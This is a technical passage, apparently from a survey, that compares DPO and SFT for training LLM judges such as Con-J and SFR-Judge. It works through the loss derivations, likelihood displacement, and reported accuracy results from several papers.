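The KL divergence measures how far the judge's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. The constant $\eta$, which many papers write as $\beta$, sets the price of moving. The best possible judge has a known form:

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\eta}$$

Each judgment keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the starting model is right 40% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a right judgment and 0 for a wrong one. With $\eta = 0.5$, the best judge is right 83% of the time. With $\eta = 2$, the penalty for moving away from the starting model is larger, and the best judge is right only 52% of the time.

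Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible judgment. Rafailov and colleagues avoided this by solving the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \eta \log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)} + \eta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between two rewards. Two judgments of the same input have the same $Z(x)$, so that term cancels. If $y^+$ is the right judgment and $y^-$ the wrong one, the loss for the pair is

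$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \eta\left[\log \frac{p(y^+ \mid x)}{p_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{p(y^- \mid x)}{p_0(y^- \mid x)}\right]$$

The margin $m$ is 0 at the start of training, because the judge and the reference model are identical, so every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the right judgment by 2 and lowers that of the wrong one by 8. With $\eta = 0.1$, the margin is now 1 and the loss is 0.31. The strength of each update is proportional to $\eta\,\sigma(-m)$, which has fallen from 0.050 to 0.027, so pairs that the judge already separates well have less influence on training.

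The reference model keeps length from dominating the comparison. If every token has probability 0.8, a 200-token judgment has a log-probability of about −45 and a 50-token judgment about −11, regardless of which is right. Dividing by the reference probabilities removes this difference and leaves only the change since training began. The reference model has to stay frozen because if it were updated along with the judge, both ratios would remain at 1.

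It restrains the judge less than the derivation suggests. The Bradley-Terry model describes choices in which the better option sometimes loses, as happens with human preferences. But when developers sort judgments by a fixed label, the right one always wins. The loss then keeps falling as the margin between the two judgments grows and never reaches a minimum, so developers have to decide when to stop training.

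The loss also depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. In the example above, the margin would still be 1 if the log-probability of the right judgment fell by 10 and that of the wrong one by 20. The right judgment would then be about 22,000 times less likely than before training, with the same loss of 0.31. To discourage this, developers often add the SFT loss on the right judgment, with a weight $\alpha$:

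$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y^+)$$

### Con-J: learning from its own judgments

Ye and colleagues trained Con-J from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose chat model. Their data consisted of pairs of answers that people had compared, about 120,000 in creative writing and 50,000 each in mathematics and code. The labels came without reasons, so the model had to write the rationales itself.

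For each pair of answers, the model first writes eight judgments. The prompt specifies a fixed format with two fields, a rationale and the number of the better answer. The researchers sample at temperature 1, which makes the judgments vary.

Ye and colleagues then check each verdict against the human label. A judgment without a readable verdict, such as one cut off by the 512-token limit, counts as wrong. When they left out this rule, Con-J's judgments grew longer and longer during training. But the rule also means that some pairs train the model to be brief rather than to assess the answers.

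The paper's algorithm pairs every right judgment with every wrong one, so four right and four wrong judgments would give 16 pairs. But the maximum given in the text is four, so each judgment probably appears in only one pair.

If all eight judgments agree, they can't provide a pair of one right and one wrong judgment. Ye and colleagues therefore also give the model a hint that one answer is better and ask it to explain why. They do this once with the correct hint and once with the incorrect one, which yields one right and one wrong judgment. They describe hints as a remedy for unanimous samples, but their algorithm adds a hinted pair for every input. The training prompt omits the hint, so Con-J learns from the hinted judgments as if it had written them unaided.

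Finally, the researchers train the model on the pairs, with the original Qwen2-7B-Instruct as the frozen reference. They give the SFT term a weight of only $\alpha = 10^{-6}$. They feared that a larger weight could quickly raise the probability of Con-J's right judgments, which all share the same two-field template, and that this would harm the judge.

### SFR-Judge: three kinds of pairs

Wang and colleagues trained SFR-Judge on a larger and more varied collection. They drew on 22 datasets, most with human labels, and wrote an evaluation rubric for each. The judge learned to rate single answers, compare two answers, and decide whether an answer meets a criterion. They trained versions with 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters on 680,000 pairs of three kinds, in a ratio of 70:15:15.

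| Kind of pair | What the judge receives | Preferred text | Rejected text | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale and verdict | Criteria, request, answer or answers | A rationale with the right verdict | A rationale with a wrong verdict | 476,000 |
| Verdict alone | The same, with no rationale requested | The right verdict | A wrong verdict | 102,000 |
| Response deduction | Criteria, request, a right judgment | The original answer or answers | A weaker model's attempt to reconstruct them | 102,000 |

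To make the pairs with rationales, the researchers had a teacher model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, write 20 judgments per input, then sorted them by verdict. They made the verdict-only pairs by removing the rationales and changing the instructions to match. The verdict-only pairs were meant to address the dilution problem, and leaving them out noticeably lowered accuracy on comparisons, even when the judge wrote a rationale at test time.

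Response deduction reverses the usual task by giving the judge a question and a judgment and having it write the two answers. For example, the judge might receive the decimals question and a judgment stating that one answer is correct but short, while the other is well formatted but wrong. Wang and colleagues intended this to teach the judge which properties of an answer lead to which judgment. The rejected text comes from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is given the judgment but not the original answers. Since a judgment never preserves every detail, the reconstruction should be less faithful than the original. These pairs contrast responses rather than judgments, and the preferred response may be a bad answer.

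The SFR-Judges also differ from Con-J in the source of their training judgments. Rafailov and colleagues say that the texts in each DPO pair should ideally come from the reference model. This is true of Con-J, apart from its hints, and of the largest SFR-Judge, which starts from the teacher itself. The two smaller SFR-Judges learn from the teacher's judgments, which they might rarely have written themselves.

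Wang and colleagues later trained the 8-billion-parameter judge with DPO on 12,500 more pairs of judgments, about answers that draw on supplied documents. Lower values of $\eta$ let the judge move further from its reference model and specialize more. At $\eta = 0.01$, it scored 55.6% on a benchmark for this task and lost little of its general accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, given the same training directly, scored at best 45.2%.

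### The mirror-image argument

Ye and colleagues give an intuitive reason for preferring DPO to imitation. Depending on the input, the right judgment may be "Answer 1 has logical errors, so the better answer is 2" or "Answer 2 has logical errors, so the better answer is 1." These judgments have opposite meanings but almost the same words, so a judge trained with SFT may learn the sentence pattern instead of learning to find the errors.

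SFT also trains the judge to find the errors. Suppose the error is in answer 1 for half the inputs and in answer 2 for the other half. A judge that has learned only the pattern gives each number a probability of 0.5 at the first blank, for a loss of 0.69. The second number follows from the first, so it adds no loss. The judge can remove the 0.69 only by using the content of the answers to tell which one has the error. The shared words weaken this training signal but don't eliminate it.

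DPO removes some of the shared text from the comparison. To see how much, split both judgments at the first token where they differ. Let $s$ be the identical prefix, $a$ and $b$ the first differing tokens, and $u$ and $v$ everything after them, so that $y^+ = (s,a,u)$ and $y^- = (s,b,v)$. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its parts:

$$\log p(y^+ \mid x) = \log p(s \mid x) + \log p(a \mid x,s) + \log p(u \mid x,s,a)$$

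The wrong judgment has the same first term, $\log p(s \mid x)$, and the margin subtracts one from the other. Write $\Delta$ for the change in a part's log-probability relative to the reference model. Then

$$m = \eta\big[\Delta(a \mid x,s) - \Delta(b \mid x,s) + \Delta(u \mid x,s,a) - \Delta(v \mid x,s,b)\big]$$

Whenever the two judgments open with the same words, the terms for those words cancel exactly in the DPO loss, so the loss does not depend on how likely the model makes them.

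Text after the first difference does not cancel in this way. In the mirror-image pair, the shared prefix is the word "Answer". The phrase "has logical errors" appears in both judgments, but it follows "Answer 1" in one and "Answer 2" in the other. Suppose answer 1 contains the error. Training might raise the probability of the phrase after "Answer 1" from 0.2 to 0.3 and lower it after "Answer 2" from 0.2 to 0.1. The phrase then adds $\eta(\log 1.5 - \log 0.5)$, or about $1.1\eta$, to the margin. This is useful because the judge has become less likely to attribute an error to the correct answer.

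In practice, two of Con-J's sampled judgments share the opening of the template and perhaps a few words, then diverge. A stock phrase may come early in one and late in the other. If the phrase is equally common in right and wrong judgments and appears in similar contexts, DPO raises its probability about as often as it lowers it, so the updates cancel only on average. SFT, by contrast, only raises the phrase's probability. The mirror-image argument is therefore right about the direction of the effect, but the cancellation is exact for only a small part of most judgments.

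Ye and colleagues also cite evidence that SFT can make wrong outputs more likely. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-70B-Chat on only correct solutions to school mathematics problems, and the probability of incorrect solutions rose almost as much as that of correct ones. DPO with an SFT term raised the probability of correct solutions and lowered that of incorrect ones.

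A judge can improve even as the probability of wrong texts rises. Suppose SFT raises the probability of a shared prefix from 0.01 to 0.10 and lowers the probability of the wrong choice after it from 0.5 to 0.4. The probability of the prefix followed by the wrong choice rises eightfold, from 0.005 to 0.04, but after the prefix the judge now makes the right choice 60% of the time instead of 50%.

Accuracy is better evidence. In experiments by Pang and colleagues, SFT on the correct solutions reached 65.2% accuracy, plain DPO on the pairs reached 61.8%, and DPO with an SFT term reached 73.1%. If cancelling the shared text were enough, plain DPO should have beaten SFT.

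### Bare verdicts gain little from contrast

The mirror-image argument should be easiest to defend when the judge writes only a verdict, since nothing else is there to distract it. In that case, however, the two losses are nearly the same. Suppose the judge can output only the right letter or the wrong one, and let $z$ be the log-odds of the right letter. The SFT loss then has the Bradley-Terry form, $-\log \sigma(z)$. If $z_0$ is the log-odds under the reference model, the four log-probabilities in the DPO margin combine into $z - z_0$:

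$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\eta(z - z_0)\big)$$

Both losses fall as $z$ rises and differ only in scale and starting point, so the wrong verdict in the DPO pair adds no information.

Scale and starting point still affect which examples matter most. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes $z$ upwards at the start of training, with $\eta = 0.1$.

| Starting probability of the right verdict | SFT | DPO |
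|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A higher learning rate can make up for DPO's smaller gradients, but DPO would still start by weighting all inputs equally, whereas SFT gives more weight to those the judge gets wrong. DPO's gradient also shrinks more slowly as the judge improves. If the judge starts undecided, the gradient halves only when $z$ reaches 11, where the probability of the right verdict is already 99.998%. For bare verdicts, SFT therefore seems to weight inputs more sensibly.

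When SFR-Judge's verdict-only pairs concern a choice between two answers, they therefore contain the same information as labelled examples for SFT. Their benefit probably comes from putting the whole training signal on the verdict, which SFT can do too. The two methods differ a little for ratings from 1 to 5. If the right score is 2 and the teacher wrongly gave a 4, DPO pushes directly against the 4, while SFT raises the probability of 2 relative to all the other scores.

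The main advantage of contrast must therefore come from the rationales and the choice of negatives. A right judgment of the decimals question would not give "B is careful and clearly laid out" as a reason to choose B, so SFT never trains directly on that mistake. DPO can use a wrong judgment containing that sentence as the negative, which makes the sentence less likely. But DPO also lowers the probability of "Better answer: B" after a rationale that praises B, even though that verdict follows from the rationale. This may be one reason Con-J's rationales and verdicts matched less well as training went on.

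Without hints, developers can build pairs only for inputs on which the sampled judgments disagree, and these inputs are likely to be the most instructive. Developers could select the same inputs for imitation, so a comparison of the two methods is fair only if both are trained on the same inputs.

The equivalence also assumes that the judge has only two possible outputs, so training it to prefer one makes that one more likely. A real model can write any token, so the preferred output can lose probability to a third. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train models to prefer one single-word reply to another on a single prompt. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. Most of the lost probability went to variants such as "yes", which a judge's user could handle by accepting both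 spellings. When they trained the smaller OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose.

### Rationales written to fit a hint

Hints matter most where the judge is most consistent. If a judge is right 5% of the time on some input, eight independent samples will all be wrong 66% of the time. The only right judgment is then the one produced with a hint. Training on such an input could improve the judge the most, but the judge is also unlikely to be able to explain why the labelled answer is better. Its justification may be made up or cite something irrelevant, such as the layout.

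The label check cannot detect an invented reason, because the hint has already set the verdict. When the model fails to follow the template, Con-J prompts it for a rationale alone and inserts that next to the verdict from the hint. DPO then trains the judge to prefer the whole text, including any invented reason.

Both judgments in a hinted pair come from prompts with hints, so a judge cannot tell them apart by recognizing the style of a hinted rationale. Hints also seem to be worth using, since removing them lowered Con-J's accuracy in mathematics from 85.0% to 77.4%, though this also removed every input with unanimous samples. A developer can reduce the need for hints by sampling more. If a judge is right 5% of the time on an input, 20 samples, as in SFR-Judge, give it a 64% chance of producing at least one right judgment, compared with 34% for 8 samples.

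Rationales written without hints can still be unsound. Wang and colleagues did not check whether the teacher's rationales supported its verdicts. In a small trial by Ye and colleagues, better rationales raised accuracy. With equal numbers of pairs, accuracy was 67.6% when GPT-4o had rated the preferred rationales highly and 64.3% when it had not.

### Negatives that are wrong in obvious ways

A wrong judgment is most useful when the judge can tell it is wrong only by examining the answers. If the wrong judgments are also clumsier or shorter than the right ones, the judge can lower its loss by learning to avoid clumsy or short judgments.

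Wang and colleagues tested this with two 8-billion-parameter judges. The right judgments in both training sets came from the 70-billion-parameter teacher. The wrong ones came from the same teacher in the "hard" set and from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the "easy" set.

| Measure | Hard pairs | Easy pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on comparisons | 78.8% | 77.6% |
| Same verdict after swapping the answers | 85.9% | 80.7% |
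| Correlation on single ratings | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy on yes-or-no criteria | 85.5% | 84.5% |

Accuracy fell only slightly with easy pairs, but the judge became noticeably more sensitive to the order of the answers, possibly because the easy pairs taught it to tell two models' writing apart, which doesn't help it evaluate answers. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the weaker model's judgments may differ in the kind of mistake as well as in style. Wang and colleagues used the stronger teacher for all judgments in the final SFR-Judge, but the response deduction pairs still matched original answers with text from an 8-billion-parameter model.

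Easy negatives can also harm the judge after it has learned to reject them. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that as DPO keeps lowering the probability of a rejected text, the model's confidence in most other texts also falls, much faster than under SFT, and probability becomes concentrated on outputs the model already favoured. It is one of several works that describe this "squeezing effect".

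In principle, the factor $\sigma(-m)$ protects against this by weakening the update as the margin grows. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that read both images and text, argues that this is often not enough for easy negatives. For example, suppose $\eta = 0.1$ and the log-probability of the wrong judgment has fallen by 20 while that of the right one hasn't changed. The wrong judgment is now almost 500 million times less likely than at the start, but the update still has 24% of its initial strength. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) proposes weakening the push against a rejected text only once that text has become very improbable, because other rejected texts still carry useful information.

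Con-J's hinted pairs may be especially prone to this problem. If all eight samples favour answer A, the judge would be unlikely to favour B without the hint. When B is the wrong answer, DPO starts by lowering the probability of a judgment that was already improbable.

### Falling probability of the preferred judgment

Pang and colleagues saw the probability of correct solutions fall during plain DPO, especially when the model had first been fine-tuned on those solutions. The probability rose when they added the SFT term. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found the same pattern in a toy example, where plain DPO drove the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected response towards zero, and an SFT term prevented this.

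Razin and colleagues call the fall likelihood displacement and trace it mainly to similarity between the two texts. As it processes a text, a language model computes a hidden vector at each position, from which it predicts the next token. Let $H^+$ be the sum of these vectors for the preferred text and $H^-$ the sum for the rejected text. Their measure of similarity, the CHES score, is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

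The first term is large when the two sums are long and point the same way. Pairs with higher scores contributed more to displacement, and simpler measures of similarity, such as shared tokens, did not identify these pairs as well.

This creates a conflict for judges, because mirror-image judgments direct the loss to the few words that matter but are also about as similar as two opposite judgments can be. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) shows that, in a deliberately crude model that ignores word order, DPO moves probability away from the preferred text and towards texts made up only of the tokens that most distinguish it from the rejected one. If two judgments were identical except that the preferred one ended with "A" and the rejected one with "B", DPO in this model would favour a string of A's. Real language models take word order into account, so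 this result shows a possible problem with the loss but doesn't predict how they will behave.

A judge may become less likely to produce one particular right judgment without becoming less accurate, because many rationales can support the same verdict and the lost probability may go to other sound judgments. Results from Con-J are consistent with this. Ye and colleagues trained a version without the SFT term and measured the implicit reward of right judgments, $\eta \log (p/p_0)$, on test data. It was negative in all three domains: −0.46 in code, −0.73 in creative writing and −2.37 in mathematics. This version was clearly less accurate only in mathematics, at 81.3% against 85.0%.

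It is unclear whether the SFT term caused that difference, because its weight in Con-J is so small. The table compares three recipes on a hypothetical 100-token judgment with a 900-token input. The weight is how strongly the SFT term pushes up the log-probability of the right judgment. The DPO term pushes up the same log-probability with weight $\eta\,\sigma(-m)$, which starts at 0.05 if $\eta = 0.1$ and shrinks as the margin $m$ grows.

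| Recipe | Weight of the SFT term | Margin at which it overtakes DPO's push |
|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues: divided by output length | 0.01 | 2.2 |
| SFR-Judge: divided by input and output length | 0.001 | 4.6 |
| Con-J: $\alpha = 10^{-6}$ | 0.000001 | 11.5 |

The DPO loss for a pair is about 0.00001 at a margin of 11.5, so Con-J's SFT term would matter only for pairs the judge had already separated almost completely. The gap in mathematics could instead come from ordinary variation between training runs.

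Even a larger SFT term may not be enough. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% as probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs with the highest CHES scores prevented this drop more effectively than adding an SFT term. For a judge, the same filter might remove the pairs that differ only in the deciding words. Wang and colleagues got better judges from pairs that were harder to tell apart, but they counted pairs as harder when one model had written both judgments, which doesn't necessarily make the judgments' hidden vectors more similar.

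## Imitation and contrast compared on the same data

Several groups have compared the two losses by training the same model with SFT and with DPO on roughly the same data. DPO usually produced the better judge, sometimes by 20 points. But the SFT judges were often weaker than they needed to be, so these results probably overstate how much a judge learns from wrong judgments. Judges trained with both losses usually did best.

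### Con-J without its wrong judgments

Ye and colleagues trained a version of Con-J with SFT only on the correct judgments, using the same starting model and human labels as Con-J. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of this version, the other versions they tested, and a scalar reward model trained on the same labels.

| Judge | Creative writing | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
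| SFT on right judgments | 54.6 | 64.2 | 63.5 |
| Con-J without hints | 61.3 | 77.4 | 68.2 |
| Con-J without the SFT term | 72.2 | 81.3 | 70.3 |
| Con-J writing only verdicts | 72.6 | 84.1 | 71.0 |
| Con-J in full | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |
| Scalar reward model that reads both answers | 69.2 | 84.6 | 69.6 |

SFT raised accuracy by 1 to 2 points and the full method by 8 to 22. Ye and colleagues credit the contrasting judgments, but two other rows suggest that the labels alone were enough for most of the gain. The scalar model learns from the bare label, with a loss much like that of SFT on a one-letter verdict. It was trained on no written judgments, right or wrong, yet it scored 20 points higher than the SFT judge in mathematics. The version of Con-J that writes only verdicts did about as well as the full one, and when the outputs are bare verdicts, the wrong one in a DPO pair adds no information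 to the right one. The SFT judge somehow failed to learn the labels from the written judgments.

One suspect is that this judge was copying its own writing. Suppose a model trains on all its own samples, right and wrong. It already writes each text as often as the text appears in the data, so the updates cancel on average and it learns nothing. Dropping the wrong samples breaks this balance. Let $P_R(x)$ be the total probability that the model gives to judgments of $x$ with the right verdict, and let $\nabla$ denote the change in the model's parameters that raises a quantity fastest. Averaged over the model's own right judgments, the first SFT update is

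$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log p(y \mid x) \,\big|\, y \text{ is right}\big] = \nabla \log P_R(x)$$

The wording averages out, and what remains makes a right verdict more likely. The first DPO update on a right and a wrong sample averages

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\Big[\nabla \log P_R(x) - \nabla \log\big(1 - P_R(x)\big)\Big]$$

Both expressions are positive multiples of $\nabla P_R(x)$, so for any one input the two losses initially push the judge in the same direction, and leaving out the wrong judgments puts SFT at no disadvantage. This result assumes samples drawn without hints and covers only the first step. After that, the judge changes while its training samples stay the same. But FARE, whose developers drew new samples each round, improved a good deal by copying its own right judgments, so a judge can learn this way.

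Poor tuning is a more likely cause. Each judgment mostly pushes the model towards its own wording, and this noise cancels out only over many examples and with large enough steps. The learning rate sets the size of those steps. Ye and colleagues list a rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for Con-J and $9 \times 10^{-6}$ for the scalar model, but none for the SFT version. If the SFT version used Con-J's rate, its steps may have been too small to move it far from the untrained model, which would be consistent with its scores staying within two points of that model's.

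### SFR-Judge without DPO

In the corresponding experiment, Wang and colleagues trained several versions of the 8-billion-parameter SFR-Judge, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The judge copied a stronger teacher instead of itself.

| Training | Comparisons (accuracy) | Yes-or-no criteria (accuracy) | Single ratings (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 82.4% | 0.55 |
| SFT only | 73.2% | 82.8% | 0.66 |
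| Both losses, no verdict-only pairs | 76.3% | 84.3% | 0.68 |
| Both losses, no response deduction | 80.3% | 84.8% | 0.70 |
| Both losses, all pairs | 80.9% | 85.4% | 0.68 |

They did not train a version without the pairs that contain rationales.

DPO helped most with comparisons, where it added 7.7 points over SFT alone. On single ratings, SFT accounted for 0.11 of the total gain of 0.13. To rate answers well, a judge has to learn where a particular rater places them on the scale, and examples show this directly. One of the four rating benchmarks also comes from the creators of Prometheus, whose data Wang and colleagues used in training.

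Without the verdict-only pairs, the judge loses 4.6 of the 7.7 points that DPO added on comparisons. The DPO and SFT losses should be nearly equivalent for bare verdicts, so DPO's gain from these pairs may come from how each loss weights short texts. At the start of training, DPO weights every pair equally, regardless of length. The SFT term in SFR-Judge is divided by the length of input and output, which gives every output token roughly equal weight. Verdict-only examples make up 15% of the pairs, but they would make up only 0.1% of the output tokens if a judgment with a rationale had 150 tokens, a pair of reconstructed answers 400, and a bare verdict one.

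If the SFT-only judge used the same term, it learned almost nothing from its bare verdicts. Averaging the loss within each example would have fixed this without needing any wrong judgments, but Wang and colleagues do not report such a run.

### A comparison with matched inputs

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) avoided several of these problems in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They studied how well a trained judge performs on answers from newer models and on new questions, and they trained every judge three ways: with SFT, with DPO, and with both losses at equal weight.

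GPT-4o wrote several judgments of each input, and the researchers kept only inputs for which it had written at least one right and one wrong judgment. SFT and DPO therefore used the same inputs. Because GPT-4o wrote both judgments in each pair, DPO could not gain by telling a stronger model's writing from a weaker one's, as it might in *FairJudge*. The researchers also tried four learning rates for SFT and used the best, $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$, while DPO got a single standard setting of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, so any advantage from tuning went to SFT. DPO still learned from twice as many judgments as SFT.

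The questions came from DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 competition math problems, and MMLU-Pro, which has 12,000 multiple-choice questions on many subjects. They yielded about 70,000 training examples in math and 10,000 from MMLU-Pro. Each input paired a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model, so the judge couldn't use style differences between models to pick the correct answer. A verdict counted as correct only if the judge picked the correct answer in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. This is stricter than the measure Wang and colleagues used, the better of two runs with the answers swapped.

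The next table shows judges trained and tested on answers from the newer models, with test questions they had not seen in training.

| Starting model | Dataset | Untrained | SFT | DPO | Both losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | DeepScaleR | 27.8% | 42.2% | 40.9% | 59.3% |
| Ministral-8B | DeepScaleR | 29.1% | 43.9% | 59.2% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-24B | DeepScaleR | 38.0% | 47.7% | 69.7% | 71.1% |
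| Ministral-8B | MMLU-Pro | 25.7% | 34.9% | 45.8% | 47.1% |
| Mistral-24B | MMLU-Pro | 36.3% | 44.0% | 55.8% | 57.3% |

With a tuned learning rate, SFT gained 8 to 15 points, far more than it gained on comparisons in the Con-J and SFR-Judge ablations. The measures differ, but this supports the suspicion that the SFT judges in those two papers were undertrained or badly weighted. DPO still beat SFT by 11 to 22 points on the two Mistral models. This is the best evidence that training judges on pairs of right and wrong judgments has a real advantage, at least for judges that write rationales.

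Llama-3.1-8B is the exception, because plain DPO did slightly worse than SFT, while the two together did far better than either. Pang and colleagues found the same order when they trained a model to solve math problems. Plain DPO may have lowered the probability of the preferred texts, which an SFT term counteracts. GPT-4o's judgments may also have been unlike anything Llama would write, and DPO works best on text from the model being trained. Singh and colleagues did not report the probabilities needed to test either explanation.

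### Newer answers, older answers and new questions

Singh and colleagues simulated the passage of time by sorting the models that wrote the answers into two groups. Older, weaker models such as Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2-7B solved 17% to 26% of the mathematics problems in a single attempt. Newer, stronger models such as Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B solved 42% to 50%.

The table gives differences in accuracy on DeepScaleR, in percentage points, calculated from the paper's figures. The first column compares the accuracy of a judge trained on older models' answers on newer models' answers with its accuracy on older ones. The next two columns show the effect of training the judge on newer answers instead. The last column compares accuracy on new questions with accuracy on questions from the training set, using fresh answers from newer models for both.

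| Judge | Newer answers instead of older | Effect of newer training data on newer answers | Effect of newer training data on older answers | New questions instead of familiar ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | −3.0 | – | – | −0.7 |
| SFT | −4.2 | +0.3 | −1.9 | −4.2 |
| DPO | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 | −2.8 |
| Both losses | −3.2 | +4.0 | −0.9 | −5.9 |
| Ministral-8B, untrained | −4.7 | – | – | +0.4 |
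| SFT | −4.0 | +2.0 | −3.3 | +0.6 |
| DPO | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 | −5.5 |
| Both losses | −3.5 | +7.6 | +2.1 | −6.4 |
| Mistral-24B, untrained | −2.7 | – | – | +0.3 |
| SFT | −0.9 | +1.1 | −1.6 | −2.4 |
| DPO | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 | −9.4 |
| Both losses | −6.2 | +5.9 | −2.9 | −10.2 |

Every judge trained on older answers did worse on newer ones, and Singh and colleagues conclude that current training does not produce judges that can handle stronger models. But the untrained judges also lost 3 to 5 points. Because they had no training data to overfit, much of the drop is probably due to stronger models' answers being harder to judge. No training loss was consistently better than the others at limiting the drop.

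Training on newer answers helped every judge evaluate newer answers, but judges trained with SFT gained at most 2 points, while those trained with DPO, with or without the SFT term, gained at least 4. All of them lost only a little accuracy on older answers, so a developer who uses DPO should benefit from replacing old training data with new even if some older models are still in use. By Singh and colleagues' accuracy figures, Mistral-24B gained 4.4 points under plain DPO, about as much as the smaller Ministral-8B. They write that larger judges gain more under DPO and credit Mistral-24B with 7.6 points, but in their figures that gain is for Ministral-8B trained with both the DPO and SFT losses.

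Keeping the old judge and training it a little longer on newer answers takes less compute than training a new one. Singh and colleagues tried this with DPO and say the two Mistral models nearly matched judges trained from scratch. But on new questions with newer answers, Mistral-24B's accuracy rose only from 65.4% to 66.1%, compared with 69.7% for training from scratch, and Ministral-8B did not improve.

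Most trained judges did worse on new questions than on familiar ones. The untrained judges did about equally well on both sets, so neither set was harder, and the trained judges may have partly memorized the right answers to the training problems. SFT lost the fewest points in most cases, and Singh and colleagues describe it as generalizing best, but it had also gained less from training. On familiar questions, SFT raised Mistral-24B's accuracy by 12.4 points and DPO raised it by 41.4. On new questions the gains were 9.7 and 31.7, so both judges kept a little over three quarters of their gains. With Llama-3.1-8B, SFT kept 80% of its gain and DPO kept 86%. SFT kept a clearly larger share only with Ministral-8B, at 101% against 83%.

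### Where DPO wins on bare verdicts

A Netflix study found that SFT and DPO did not train equally good judges when the output was a bare verdict, although in theory they should. In *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment*, Ziabari, Chan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether a user would play something from a row of recommended titles or skip the row. The label was what the user actually did. For each case, a teacher model wrote one rationale for "play" and one for "skip", and the rationale that matched the label was the preferred one.

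The table shows each judge's percentage improvement over the untrained model in macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores on the two outcomes. It also gives the ratio of "play" to "skip" predictions. The two outcomes were equally common in the data. Each judge was tested in the format it had learned.

| Training | Verdict only: gain | Verdict only: plays per skip | With rationale: gain | With rationale: plays per skip |
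|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.01 | 4.2% | 0.79 |
| SFT | 12.2% | 1.79 | 11.4% | 1.61 |
| DPO | 28.4% | 0.70 | 23.6% | 1.18 |
| SFT, then DPO | 30.6% | 0.78 | 32.2% | 1.05 |

On bare verdicts, DPO gained more than twice as much as SFT from the same labels. The difference must come from how the training ran, such as the learning rate or the number of steps. The SFT judge still heavily favoured "play", and making "skip" more likely in every case would probably have lowered its loss. This suggests that training was too short or too slow. Ziabari and colleagues give no learning rates, so readers cannot check this.

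The rationales were an unusually hard test because the teacher had argued convincingly for both outcomes from the same viewing history. In 77% of the pairs, neither rationale contained factual errors. The right rationale in these pairs was no sounder than the wrong one, but it stressed the consideration that turned out to matter, such as a user's recent viewing over older habits. SFT on such rationales also made the judge dependent on the rationale format. When the researchers asked for only a verdict, it scored 15.8% below the untrained model and predicted "play" 10.7 times as often as "skip". The DPO judge trained on rationales gained 23.4% on the same test.

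An even larger gap appears in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), where the pairs contain answers rather than judgments. With the same 2,540 pairs and the same amount of computation, DPO raised accuracy on two tests by 15.9 and 35.3 points, while SFT raised it by 3.5 and 1.9. This was not a fair test of imitation for judges, because SFT used only the preferred answers, which taught the model to write good answers but never showed it a comparison. SFT on judgments does use the preference label, since a correct judgment names the better answer.

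The comparative loss is of little use if the pairs are uninformative. *Mitigating Judgment Preference Bias in Large Language Models through Group-Based Polling* (2025) describes Genii, a method that builds pairs without human labels, using a consistency score. SFT on the preferred texts alone did worse than DPO, but accuracy also fell significantly when the researchers kept DPO and chose the preferred and rejected texts at random.

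### Combining the two losses

Atla, a company that trains models to evaluate other models, compared SFT and DPO with a third option, RPO. *Selecting a training objective for an AI evaluator* (Andrei, 2024), the company's report on the experiments, expands RPO as "relative preference optimization" and describes a method that also learns from texts written for different but related prompts. The report then describes the loss Atla used as a combination of SFT and DPO, which makes it similar to the combined losses of Con-J and SFR-Judge, which use only pairs written for the same prompt.

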